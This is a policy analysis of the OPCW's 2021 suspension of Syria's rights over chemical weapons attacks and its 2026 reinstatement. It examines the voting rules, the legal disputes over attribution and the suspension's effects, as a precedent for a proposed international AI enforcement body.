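# The OPCW's 2021 suspension of Syria's rights as an enforcement precedent for an international AI body

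## How the OPCW suspended Syria's rights

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an intergovernmental body in The Hague. It implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans states from developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons. On 21 April 2021 its member states suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation. Investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah, and the government had then missed a deadline to declare the weapons. The OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

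The suspension lasted until 9 July 2026, when the OPCW restored Syria's rights after the fall of the Assad government (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Because the case includes both the suspension and the restoration of rights, it is useful to people designing an AI body, a proposed international organisation that would check and enforce states' commitments on advanced AI.

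### The Convention and its organs

Trapp (2019) explained in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the older Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let states keep them, and that reservations by its members turned it largely into a promise not to use them first. The Convention also bans possession, and its members must destroy their stocks and production plants under international inspection.

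The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* creates three organs. The Conference of the States Parties ("the Conference") is the highest organ, and all 193 member states have one vote each in it. The Executive Council ("the Council") handles compliance cases first. Its 41 members are states that the Conference elects for two-year terms under regional quotas. The Technical Secretariat ("the Secretariat") consists of the inspectors and other staff under a Director-General, and none of them may take instructions from a government.

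In a compliance case, the Secretariat supplies facts, the Council can ask a state to correct the problem by a set date, and only the Conference can suspend the state's rights. The treaty is vaguer about who declares a state in breach. According to Trapp, who advised the negotiators, some of them thought each member would judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide.

The Council and the Conference vote under different rules, and the difference mattered in Syria's case. On questions of substance, the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. The Conference must first seek consensus. If it finds none, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying. After that, a proposal needs only two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties*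 (2013) defines as those who vote yes or no. According to an explanation Trapp reports, the rules differ because the Council must act promptly on suspected breaches, and requiring consensus there would make it too easy to block action.

Syria acceded to the Convention on 14 September 2013, during its civil war, and was bound by it from 14 October. The OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) records the destruction of all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Every state must declare its chemical weapons and facilities when it joins, but in July 2020 the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat still could not confirm that Syria's initial declaration was accurate and complete.

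### What Article XII allows

*Article XII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the measures for dealing with a breach in four short paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the Conference to take the necessary measures, as described in the other three paragraphs, to ensure compliance and remedy any situation that contravenes the treaty. The Conference must also take the Council's recommendations into account.

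Paragraph 2 provides for suspension of rights, in which a state loses votes, offices or other privileges but remains a member with all its obligations. The Council must first have asked the state to correct a problem within a specified time, and the state must have failed to do so. The Conference may then, on the Council's recommendation, "restrict or suspend the State Party's rights and privileges" until the state takes the action needed to conform. Read literally, paragraph 2 applies only when a state misses the deadline, so a state that committed a grave breach but did everything the Council asked on time could not be suspended under it.

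Paragraph 3 allows the Conference to recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, to the members where prohibited activities may seriously damage the object and purpose of the Convention. The Conference cannot order these measures, and the paragraph sets no deadline. Trapp adds that the measures differ from UN Security Council sanctions and in particular cannot involve force.

Paragraph 4 requires the Conference to bring cases of particular gravity, with its information and conclusions, to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, though somebody still has to decide that a case is grave enough. Any binding measure would then depend on the Security Council, where Russia, an ally of the Assad government, has a veto.

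The OPCW cannot expel a member. Article VIII forbids it, and every party to the treaty is automatically a member, so the OPCW cannot put a violator beyond the reach of its own inspectors. Under the same article, a member can also lose its vote if its unpaid dues reach two full years' contributions, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. Members had therefore lost their votes before 2021, but Syria was the first to lose its vote over chemical weapons.

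### From Ltamenah to a missed deadline

The three attacks that led to the sanction took place within a single week. This account comes from the OPCW (2020) report of 8 April by the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), the Secretariat unit that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. At about six in the morning on 24 March 2017, a Syrian Su-22 aircraft from Shayrat airbase dropped a bomb containing the nerve agent sarin on the south of Ltamenah, affecting at least 16 people. The following afternoon, a helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a cylinder of chlorine, which broke through the roof of the town's hospital and affected at least 30 people. On 30 March, also at about six in the morning, an Su-22 of the same brigade as the first dropped a second sarin bomb, affecting at least 60 people.

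Three years passed between these attacks and the report, and much of the delay was due to a gap in the OPCW's powers. Its Fact-Finding Mission had reported in November 2017 and June 2018 on chemical weapons use at Ltamenah, but it had no mandate for attribution, an official finding of who carried out an attack. A joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations had done that work until Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017, according to *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on The Trench, a blog about chemical disarmament. In June 2018 the Conference gave the task to the Secretariat, by a vote whose legality some members dispute, and the IIT began work a year later.

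Earlier, attributing attacks to Syria had not been enough to bring suspension. The joint team had held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, but the Council's response in November 2016 stopped well short of Article XII. Among other things, it put the Syrian programme on the agenda of all its future regular sessions. *Sanctioning Syria* counts more than 300 chemical attacks by the government between 2014 and 2018, and the 2021 suspension was based on three of them.

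The IIT worked to a standard of "reasonable grounds", which commissions of inquiry commonly use. The standard required a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with other information, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone had taken part in the attack. The IIT compared it with the test the International Criminal Court applies before issuing an arrest warrant, which is well below the proof needed to convict. Syria did not let the team visit the site, so the investigators relied on interviews, samples, munition remnants, outside experts and material from member states. The IIT called its conclusions the only ones it could reasonably reach. It wrote that attacks of this kind happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish the particular chain of command.

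According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*, the Secretariat had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. The IIT, however, said it had no authority to make a final finding of non-compliance and left that to the Council and the Conference.

The Council acted three months later. Its decision of 9 July 2020, EC-94/DEC.2, asked Syria to do three things within 90 days:

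- declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons for the three Ltamenah attacks;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed, along with its production facilities and related sites;
- resolve every outstanding issue with its initial declaration, of which Quinn and Masterson counted 19.

The vote was 29 in favour and three against (China, Iran and Russia), with nine abstentions. The Council needed 28 votes, and this was the narrowest margin in the procedure. If two of the 29 had abstained, there would have been no request, and the Conference could use paragraph 2 only after a request and a missed deadline. EC-94/DEC.2 also recommended that the Conference take action under paragraph 2 at its next session if the Director-General reported that Syria had failed to complete the measures. This meant the sponsors did not need a second vote in the Council.

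On 20 July the Director-General, Fernando Arias, wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister, Faisal Mekdad, to set out the obligations and offer the Secretariat's help, but got no answer. The 90 days ran out on 7 October, and Arias reported a week later. The OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2* (2020) is barely two pages long. It goes through the three demands in turn and finds that Syria had met none of them. Nobody had to argue about evidence for the purposes of Article XII at this stage, because the Secretariat only had to check what Syria had submitted.

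### The decision of 21 April 2021

France had a draft decision ready by 25 November 2020, with the support of 46 delegations. Because of the pandemic, the Conference split its annual session in two. It dealt mainly with the programme and budget around the start of December and left the Syrian question for a second sitting in April 2021. On 12 April the IIT published another report, which attributed a chlorine attack on Saraqib in February 2018 to the Syrian air force. The Conference voted on 21 April, after talks on a consensus text failed.

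The decision, C-25/DEC.9, appears in full in the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021). Its central inference is short. A state that was dropping sarin in 2017 cannot have declared and destroyed its whole arsenal beforehand, so the finding about the attacks also established that Syria had broken its duty to declare and destroy. The Conference then suspended three rights:

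- the right to vote in the Conference and the Council;
- the right to stand for election to the Council;
- the right to hold any office in the Conference, the Council or their subsidiary organs.

Paragraph 2 of Article XII covers rights and privileges in general, so the Conference could have suspended more of them than it did. The immediate effect on Syria was also smaller than it might seem. Syria had no seat on the Council and had been attending its meetings as an observer, so the only vote it lost that day was its vote in the Conference. The suspension's wording covers voting but does not mention consensus, which is how the Conference is supposed to take most of its decisions.

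Syria remained a member and could still attend meetings and speak. The OPCW (2021) record of the next Conference session, in December 2021, notes a statement by the Syrian delegation, and the OPCW (2024) report of a Council session in July 2024 still lists Syria as an observer. Its position came to resemble that of a state that has signed the Convention without ratifying it, such as Israel, which may attend the Conference and address it but takes no part in decisions. Unlike such a state, Syria still had all the obligations of a full member. The Conference imposed the suspension "without prejudice" to those obligations, so Syria's duties to declare, to destroy and to cooperate with the Secretariat continued.

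The suspension had no expiry date. The Conference would restore Syria's rights once the Director-General reported to the Council that Syria had completed all three measures in EC-94/DEC.2, the Council's July 2020 decision. To complete them, the government had to name the sites and stocks behind attacks it denied carrying out. The Conference separately demanded that Syria stop using chemical weapons, but doing so would not have been enough to restore its rights.

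The Conference used no other part of Article XII in C-25/DEC.9. It recommended no collective measures under paragraph 3. It instructed the Director-General to send copies of the decision to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but it did not invoke paragraph 4.

### The vote

The vote was 87 in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions, and 57 of the 193 members did not vote. A paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, gives 85 votes in favour, but paragraph 9.24 of the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) gives 87 and lists the states that cast them. The wrong figure may come from confusing the number of votes with the percentage, since 87 is about 85% of the 102 votes cast for or against.

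The share in favour was 85.3% because abstentions do not count. With 87 votes for and 15 against, the total was 102 and the motion needed 68 to pass. If all 34 abstaining states had voted no, the motion would have needed 91 of 136 votes and failed by four, with 64.0% in favour. No votes from 29 of them would have been enough to defeat the motion. If the Council's rule of two-thirds of all members had applied, the sponsors would have needed 129 votes. The 87 they received came from 45% of the membership.

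The figures by region, from *Sanctioning Syria*, show where the abstentions came from.

| Region (members) | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (52) | 11 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Asia (56) | 16 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe (23) | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean (33) | 14 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Western Europe and others (29) | 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The majority support that The Trench finds in every region holds only among the states that voted yes or no. In Africa 11 of 52 members backed the suspension, and in Asia 16 of 56. Many of the states that did not vote had not registered for the session, and some others had lost their vote over unpaid dues, so we can infer little about their opinion of Syria. We can infer more from the 34 that attended and abstained, 32 of which were African or Asian.

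### How long it took

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First Ltamenah attack | 24 March 2017 | – |
| IIT report | 8 April 2020 | 1,111 |
| Council request | 9 July 2020 | 92 |
| Director-General's report | 14 October 2020 | 97 |
| Conference decision | 21 April 2021 | 189 |

The sanction came 1,489 days after the first attack, a little over four years, and 378 days after the IIT's report. About three-quarters of the time had passed before the OPCW had a named culprit. Most of the delay after that came from a 90-day deadline that the Council chose and from the schedule of the Conference, which normally meets once a year and in this case had to wait for the second half of a divided session. A body that already had the power of attribution on the day of the attack, and could convene its members at short notice, might have gone through the same steps much faster. The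 Convention does allow the Council to request a special session of the Conference, which must then normally meet within 30 days, but in 2020 the Council chose to leave the matter to the next regular session.

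## Three views of the suspension

### Suspension as enforcement

When France introduced the draft decision on 20 April 2021, its ambassador accused Syria of three separate breaches of the Convention: using chemical weapons, submitting an incomplete initial declaration, and refusing to give the IIT visas or information (Vassy, 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Luis Vassy Permanent Representative of the French Republic*). If the IIT was a lawful body, the refusal was a breach regardless of who bombed Ltamenah, because members promise to cooperate with the Secretariat.

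Vassy called the penalty "extremely balanced" because Syria could still speak at the OPCW. In July 2021 Vassy told the Council that doing nothing "would have been a compromise of principle" and that the suspension could be reversed. The European Union's foreign policy chief considered the suspension "an appropriate response", in a statement excerpted in EU Neighbours' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2021).

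Trapp and Tang (2021) gave the fullest defence of the suspension in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, a paper for UNIDIR. They described it as a shift from a "managerial" to a "coercive" approach. Under the managerial approach, the OPCW treats a breach as a problem to solve together with the state concerned. For example, when some members were going to miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stocks, the Conference set out further steps and progress reports, and avoided calling anyone non-compliant. Trapp and Tang think this works well for a state that lacks money or expertise, but much less well for one that could comply and refuses. They also see a danger that other governments will look for their own solutions outside the Convention if the OPCW does not act firmly in such a case.

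They answer the complaint about voting by pointing out that the treaty provides for decisions by vote and gives no state a veto, so that neither delay nor a privileged member can stop a majority from acting against a violator. A violator's allies can still block a decision in the Conference, however, if they cast more than a third of the yes and no votes. Tang, who makes this argument, advised the Chinese delegation at the treaty negotiations, though China later voted against the suspension.

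### How the OPCW came to name culprits

Most objections to the suspension go back to the Conference's June 2018 decision to have the Secretariat identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The Security Council had voted unanimously in August 2015 to create the joint UN–OPCW team that previously did this work. According to the Arms Control Association's *Responses to Violations of the Norm Against Chemical Weapons*, the team held the Syrian government responsible for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two.

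The team needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, and Russia vetoed three attempts to do so in late 2017. The first veto came on 24 October, two days before the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. On 17 November Russia vetoed a one-month extension that Japan had proposed to allow further talks, and the mandate expired that evening. Russia said it would discuss reviving the team once members agreed that its "systemic shortcomings" needed fixing.

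Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, called the resulting lack of attribution a "major gap" (Arms Control Association, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). The United Kingdom, where the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal had been poisoned with a nerve agent in March 2018, called for a special session of the Conference. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thirty other states backed the British draft, and the Conference rejected five amendments before adopting the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2018) blamed the result on bribery and blackmail.

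Paragraph 10 of the OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, is the basis of the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). The paragraph covers anyone who carries out a chemical attack in Syria, including rebel groups. For attacks elsewhere, paragraph 20 lets the Director-General help identify those responsible if the state where the attack happened asks. The Conference had therefore made attribution compulsory for Syria but voluntary for the other 192 member states, which gave some support to complaints about selective treatment.

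### The argument about the mandate

The Russian Federation (2021) called the day of the suspension "truly a black day" and said the OPCW had turned from a technical platform into a political tool for "rigged trials". The states that voted no made three arguments, about the OPCW's mandate, the evidence and the use of voting, and some are much better than others.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) holds that no organ of the OPCW has a mandate to attribute violations unless the members first amend the Convention. It treats attribution as part of the power to coerce states, which only the Security Council has. Pakistan (2021) agreed and refused to support any measure based on the work of the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team. Cuba (2018) described the OPCW as "a purely technical Organisation" and noted that grave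 violations go to the UN under paragraph 36 of Article VIII.

India's objection is harder to dismiss as loyalty to Syria, because India said it was open to timely attribution within the Convention's framework. *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (Embassy of India in the Netherlands, 2018) warns that the decision would give the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers" and make the investigator a judge as well. India considered this tantamount to amending the Convention.

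The text of Article VIII mostly supports the sponsors. The Conference may take decisions on any matter related to the Convention, and it must review compliance. The Secretariat carries out its listed tasks and any functions the Conference delegates to it. Under the paragraph that Cuba relied on, the Council brings grave and urgent cases to the UN, but it also recommends measures to the Conference, so the UN is an additional route. The Council must also pass on its "conclusions", which suggests that the OPCW can reach its own.

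Orakhelashvili (2020) makes the best legal argument against the attribution decision, in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*. He starts from an International Court of Justice ruling that a procedurally correct vote does not make a decision valid if it exceeds the organisation's powers. An organisation may do things its treaty does not mention, but only if they are of the same general kind as the things it does mention. He argues that verification is about whether a state has told the truth about what it possesses, while attribution is about how it behaved in a war. He also argues that even if the Conference could have set up its own attribution body, it could not hand the task to the Secretariat, whose role is to assist and advise.

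This seems too narrow. The Convention bans use as well as possession, and the Conference could hardly review compliance with a ban on use without asking who had used the weapons. Orakhelashvili quotes the clause on delegated functions but gives it little weight. He also rejects the boldest part of the Russian case, that only the Security Council can make a finding of responsibility, because such a finding is not an act of coercion. His practical objection is stronger. The Security Council had ordered Syria to give the joint team full access, and he sees no comparable power in the OPCW to get investigators into the country.

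The reply to India's objection is that the IIT formally leaves the verdict to the member states. It is less clear how closely the delegates examined the evidence before they voted, and China complained that they had not discussed the report enough. Trapp and Tang regard the 2018 decision as valid unless a member challenges it through the Convention's procedure for settling disputes.

### The argument about the evidence

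Iran (2021) said the IIT had relied on unreliable open sources and had not kept a proper chain of custody, the record of who has held each sample since its collection. According to CCTV+'s *China votes against decision on suspending Syria's rights* (2021), China complained that the team had broken the Convention's verification rules by not investigating at the site.

The team did not visit the site, but if that made its finding worthless, any accused state could protect itself by refusing visas, as Syria had.

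Supporters of the suspension sometimes claimed more than the IIT had. Vassy told the Conference that "we are now certain" who had carried out the attacks, although the IIT had found only reasonable grounds for attributing them. Trapp and Tang describe that standard as consistent with those used in criminal prosecutions, but this is true only of the early stages of a prosecution.

The suspension also did not rest entirely on the IIT. A separate OPCW team had been documenting gaps in Syria's initial declaration since 2014, and Syria would have missed the Council's deadline for resolving them even if the IIT had never existed. Iran argued that the decision ignored Syria's cooperation, citing its 88 monthly reports and the destruction of its 27 declared plants, but a state can do both and still hide part of its arsenal. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)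 reports that in May 2026, after Assad's fall, the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets from his time in power. The find confirms that the declaration was incomplete, but it does not establish who bombed Ltamenah.

### The argument about voting

Pakistan complained of a "tyranny of numbers". It argued that disarmament had succeeded at the OPCW through consent and compromise, and that the organisation would lose its worldwide support if voting replaced them. China had made a similar protest in the Council the year before. The *Chinese Delegation's Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) objected that some members were forcing another vote while questions about the IIT remained open.

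This fails as a legal argument, because the Convention requires the Conference to vote when it cannot reach consensus. The Conference had already voted on contested matters before the Syrian dispute. *The CWC at 25*, a 2023 journal article, recounts that in 2011 the Conference had to vote on the missed deadlines for destroying stockpiles because Iran alone opposed the proposal. A strict consensus rule would also have let Syria veto its own suspension in 2021, since it still had its rights when the Conference voted.

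The evidence for Pakistan's prediction about lost support is mixed. Trapp and Tang accept that voting has increased tensions, and *The CWC at 25* describes a membership polarised over attribution. But between 2018 and 2021 the yes votes rose from 82 to 87 and the no votes fell from 24 to 15. In an early count, Jean Pascal Zanders, the disarmament researcher who runs The Trench, found that only two states had moved from no to yes, while twelve had moved from no to abstaining or being absent (*Remarks at the CWCC webinar on 'Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons'*, The Trench, 2021). This suggests that most of the states that stopped voting no had not become supporters.

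The Council could still reach consensus after the suspension. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency, reports that the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026. By then Syria had a different government, and members had much less to disagree about. As recently as November 2025, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) quoted a Chinese diplomat complaining that OPCW members increasingly resorted to votes.

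Iran raised a narrower objection, which got less attention, that the Conference had not followed the procedure for acting on the Council's recommendation. In July 2020 the Council had decided "to recommend" action if Syria failed to comply. This could be read as a promise to make a recommendation later, which would have required another Council vote, or as a conditional recommendation, which required only the Director-General's report that Syria had failed to comply. The second reading fits better because the Council had already named the Conference's next session as the time to act, but clearer drafting would have avoided the dispute.

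### Too weak, or badly aimed

Other critics accepted that the OPCW could punish Syria but doubted that doing so would achieve much. Just Security's 2021 analysis *The Eroding Norms Against Chemical Weapons Use* calls the suspension "a modest step". Trapp and Tang, who supported the suspension, also describe the OPCW's sanctions as limited in scope and impact.

A Just Security analysis called for members to demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site that a member suspects. No member has ever requested one. Trapp and Tang think the explicit accusation may deter governments. The analysis appears to be mistaken in stating that Syria could lawfully refuse, since the OPCW describes these inspections as carrying "no right of refusal". Syria could still have refused in practice, and the analysis's point that a refusal would strengthen the case against it holds. A bigger difficulty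 is that inspectors need a specific site to visit, and the analysis concedes that details of Syria's undeclared sites were unknown.

It also proposed that the IIT investigate chemical attacks in every country, which would end the special treatment of Syria. Masterson (2021) had asked for the same change in a paper for the Arms Control Association two months before the vote, and wanted members to specify in advance which rights a violator could lose. By design, Article XII does not match penalties to types of breach. A fixed list would make the threat clearer but give the Conference less room to fit the penalty to the case.

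Just Security also demanded criminal trials, including Assad's. France said later in 2021, in a statement circulated by the OPCW (2022), that "the OPCW is not a tribunal" and that prosecutions would take place elsewhere. The OPCW's work can still support those prosecutions, because the 2018 decision requires the Secretariat to preserve its information and share it with a UN body that prepares case files on crimes in Syria. Governments can also act against individuals without waiting for a court. EU Neighbours' *Syria* (2021) records that the EU had already sanctioned five senior Syrian officials and scientists.

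Zanders called the suspension an important step, but he expected the IIT to keep publishing reports about older and older attacks. He worried that if each report led to more punishment, Syria might see no point in cooperating, as he thought had happened with Iraq in the 1990s. He wanted courts to deal with criminal guilt, and asked governments and campaigners to start planning an "end game" that would bring Syria back to cooperative disarmament.

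The sponsors could reply that Syria was being punished for what it was still hiding, and could end the suspension by declaring it. But the conditions were less fixed than this suggests, because the list of outstanding issues with Syria's declaration could grow. In July 2021 Vassy told the Council that the number of issues had just reached twenty. A government that doubted it could ever resolve them all had less reason to start working through them.

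### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about who may attribute an attack. If only the Security Council may do so, the suspension was improper however good the evidence was, and a permanent member can prevent any finding against its allies. If the OPCW may do so too, the question remains whether a majority should be able to punish a member when dozens of others object or abstain. The Convention allows this, but Pakistan was concerned about what would happen to the organisation if the majority kept using that power.

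Zanders and Just Security accepted attribution by the OPCW and punishment by majority vote. They doubted whether losing its vote in The Hague mattered to the Syrian government. That depends on what Syria did after April 2021.

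## Whether the suspension changed Syria's conduct

The Assad government spent 1,327 days under the suspension, from 21 April 2021 until rebels overthrew it on 8 December 2024. The new government spent another 578 days under it. If the suspension influenced Assad's government, the effect should be visible before December 2024 in its use of chemical weapons, the completeness of its initial declaration or the access it gave inspectors.

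| | Before the suspension | Suspended under Assad | After Assad's fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest attack attributed to government forces | April 2018 | None | None |
| Open issues with the declaration | 19 (July 2020) | 20 (July 2021), 19 (December 2024) | 19 (June 2026) |
| Access | No visas for the IIT | Obstruction continued | Visits to suspected sites from March 2025 |

### Chemical attacks

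By June 2025 the IIT had reported on six attacks and attributed five to Assad's forces and one to the Islamic State group (Arias 2025, *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*). The most recent of the five was at Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018, three years before the Conference voted to suspend Syria. If the attacks stopped after Douma, the suspension cannot have been the reason.

Other events in 2017 and 2018 might have changed Syria's conduct. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) notes that the United States launched airstrikes after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and again after Douma. In June 2018, two months after Douma, the Conference gave the Secretariat the power to attribute chemical attacks.

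There may have been chemical attacks after the latest one attributed, because the IIT works slowly and took until 2020 to report on Ltamenah. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, dates the most recent documented incident, in the village of Khattab near Hama, to 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*). Katoub represents the government that replaced Assad's, and the OPCW has not attributed the incident to anyone. But if he is right, Syria went on using chemical weapons while suspended, which is worse for the sanction's record than if the attacks had stopped in 2018.

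The IIT attributed no chemical attacks to Assad's government for the three years before the suspension or for the period after it, so there was no change in 2021 that the suspension could explain. We cannot rule out that the suspension helped to prevent a return to such attacks, because the government still had undeclared chemical munitions and could have resumed.

### The declaration

Syria's declaration had as many open issues when Assad fell as it had in July 2020, so a new issue had replaced any that the government closed in between. Arias counts 28 rounds of consultations and 20 amendments since 2013, so the government was still talking to the OPCW and revising its account. But it never produced a declaration that the Secretariat could accept.

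The OPCW Director-General's 152nd monthly report on Syria, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (24 May 2026), repeats the long-standing finding that Syria's declaration is neither accurate nor complete. Syria had resolved seven of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised since 2014.

However, the unchanged number of open issues does not by itself prove that Assad's government was hiding things. The number was still 19 a year and a half after his fall, under a government that was letting inspectors in. Arias wrote that the new authorities knew very little about the old programme, and an issue can stay open because nobody in office knows the answer.

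Inspectors' later findings are much better evidence. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the Secretariat now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. In May 2026, inspectors found undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, together with thousands of pages of documents. According to Flatoff, the rockets included the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, which killed an estimated 1,400 people. Assad's government could have declared such weapons at any point during the suspension, and doing so was one of the conditions for getting its vote back.

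### Access for inspectors

In October 2025 the Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction from the former Syrian regime" (OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025)). This is diplomatic language in a decision meant to help the new government, and it exaggerates a little, since the OPCW did verify the destruction of the declared plants. But the Council made no exception for the years after the 2021 suspension.

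The OPCW's members do not seem to have thought the suspension was enough. On 30 November 2023 the Conference adopted C-28/DEC.12, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use and the Threat of Future Use*. It recommended collective measures against Syria to restrict trade in certain chemicals and equipment, which the Conference had not done in 2021. The Assad government was then under two kinds of OPCW pressure, and it would have been hard to tell which had caused any improvement. The number of open issues did not fall below 19 in the government's last year.

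Access changed within about three months of Assad's fall, when the Secretariat began sending teams in March 2025. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 of the suspected locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts several times. The government handed over 37 boxes of documents. Flatoff reports that Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, put the total by June at 32 visits and more than 60,000 pages of documents.

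The inspectors ran into several problems. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the inspectors could deal with them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Israel had bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, which may have destroyed evidence. In March 2026 the OPCW team left the country for several weeks because the United States and Israel had begun a war against Iran. In May 2026 the Secretariat was still waiting for safe conditions to carry out the inspections that the Council had ordered in July 2020 in response to the Ltamenah attacks.

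### How Syria got its rights back

On 8 February 2025 Arias visited Damascus, where the president and the foreign minister promised full cooperation. Qatar had helped bring this about, and for most of that year it acted for Syria in The Hague because the new government did not appoint an ambassador to the OPCW until November.

The Council's decision of 8 October 2025, EC-110/DEC.1, dealt mainly with destruction. It allowed Syria to destroy on the spot any chemical weapons it found and could not safely store or move, under a plan agreed with the Secretariat, without waiting for the Council's approval. The Council also renamed its standing agenda item on Syria to refer to "Assad-Era" weapons. It encouraged the Conference to revisit the suspension "in the event of continued and sustained progress" in eliminating what was left.

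When the Conference met the following month, Katoub told delegates that Syria wanted its rights back without waiting for the next annual session. On 28 November the Conference made that possible with decision C-30/DEC.8, which delegated the question of reinstatement to the Council, "taking into account any progress made" (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). The Conference also declared that the decision set no precedent, and it kept the matter on its own agenda.

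This let the Council restore Syria's rights without a report from the Director-General that Syria had completed all three measures. The 2021 decision had required that report and left reinstatement to the Conference. The phrase "any progress" sets no minimum, so the Council could have restored the rights after quite a small step.

The Director-General reported in May 2026 that Syria had not completed any of the three measures in the original condition. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty chemical munitions and two storage sites, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting in September. This was real progress, but Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues were still open on 29 June.

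Ten days later, on 9 July 2026, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in decision EC-112/DEC.7. Qatar submitted the draft, and 66 other states co-sponsored it. The same day, the Council approved inspection agreements for the two storage sites, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs, and a plan for verifying destruction at Al-Qutayfah. Taha reports that the OPCW attributed the reinstatement to a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall. The OPCW did not claim that Syria had met the 2021 condition.

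There was a good case for setting the condition aside. Katoub told *Arms Control Today* that he did not believe Syria would ever have a fully accurate declaration. If he is right, the condition might have kept Syria suspended permanently over secrets that its present government does not know. Zanders had worried in 2021 that Syria would come to see no point in cooperating, and a condition that a willing government could not meet would have had that effect. Syria was also still bound by all its obligations when it got its vote back, so the Council did not have to treat the unresolved issues as settled.

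The Syrian decision makes the OPCW's conditions look more negotiable than they did in 2021. Under the no-precedent clause, another suspended state could not cite the decision as giving it a right to the same treatment. But it could still ask for that treatment, and its allies in the Council would know that the members had once accepted partial compliance.

Russia and the United States both supported the reinstatement, for different reasons. In the Security Council in September, the American representative praised Syria's progress in dealing with what Assad had left behind. The Russian representative said the matter could have been settled much earlier if the Secretariat had acted in good faith. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bombs and rockets found in May, which Assad's government had not declared.

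### Destruction since July 2026

The OPCW inspected the newly declared weapons in August 2026. It confirmed that the stocks matched Syria's declaration, and it verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the OPCW had last verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions in 2014.

The bombs belonged to Category 3, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment, so they were much simpler to destroy than a nerve agent. On 24 November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that there had been "important progress" in Syria (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Two days later Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, again under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle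 l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

### What explains the change

This record counts against the claim that the sanction worked. Assad's government did not declare the hidden weapons in the more than three and a half years it had to respond. The attributed attacks had ended before the suspension began, so the suspension could not have stopped them. The government might still have behaved even worse without the suspension, but there is no second OPCW case to compare.

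The change of government explains far more of the shift in Syria's conduct than the suspension does. After years of obstruction, inspectors got into suspected sites within months of Assad's fall, while the suspension was still in force. The new leaders had fought Assad and had no reason to protect his armed forces' reputation. They also had an interest in putting the people behind the attacks on trial, and in September 2026 Syria told the Security Council that it was preparing its first court hearing on the use of chemical weapons.

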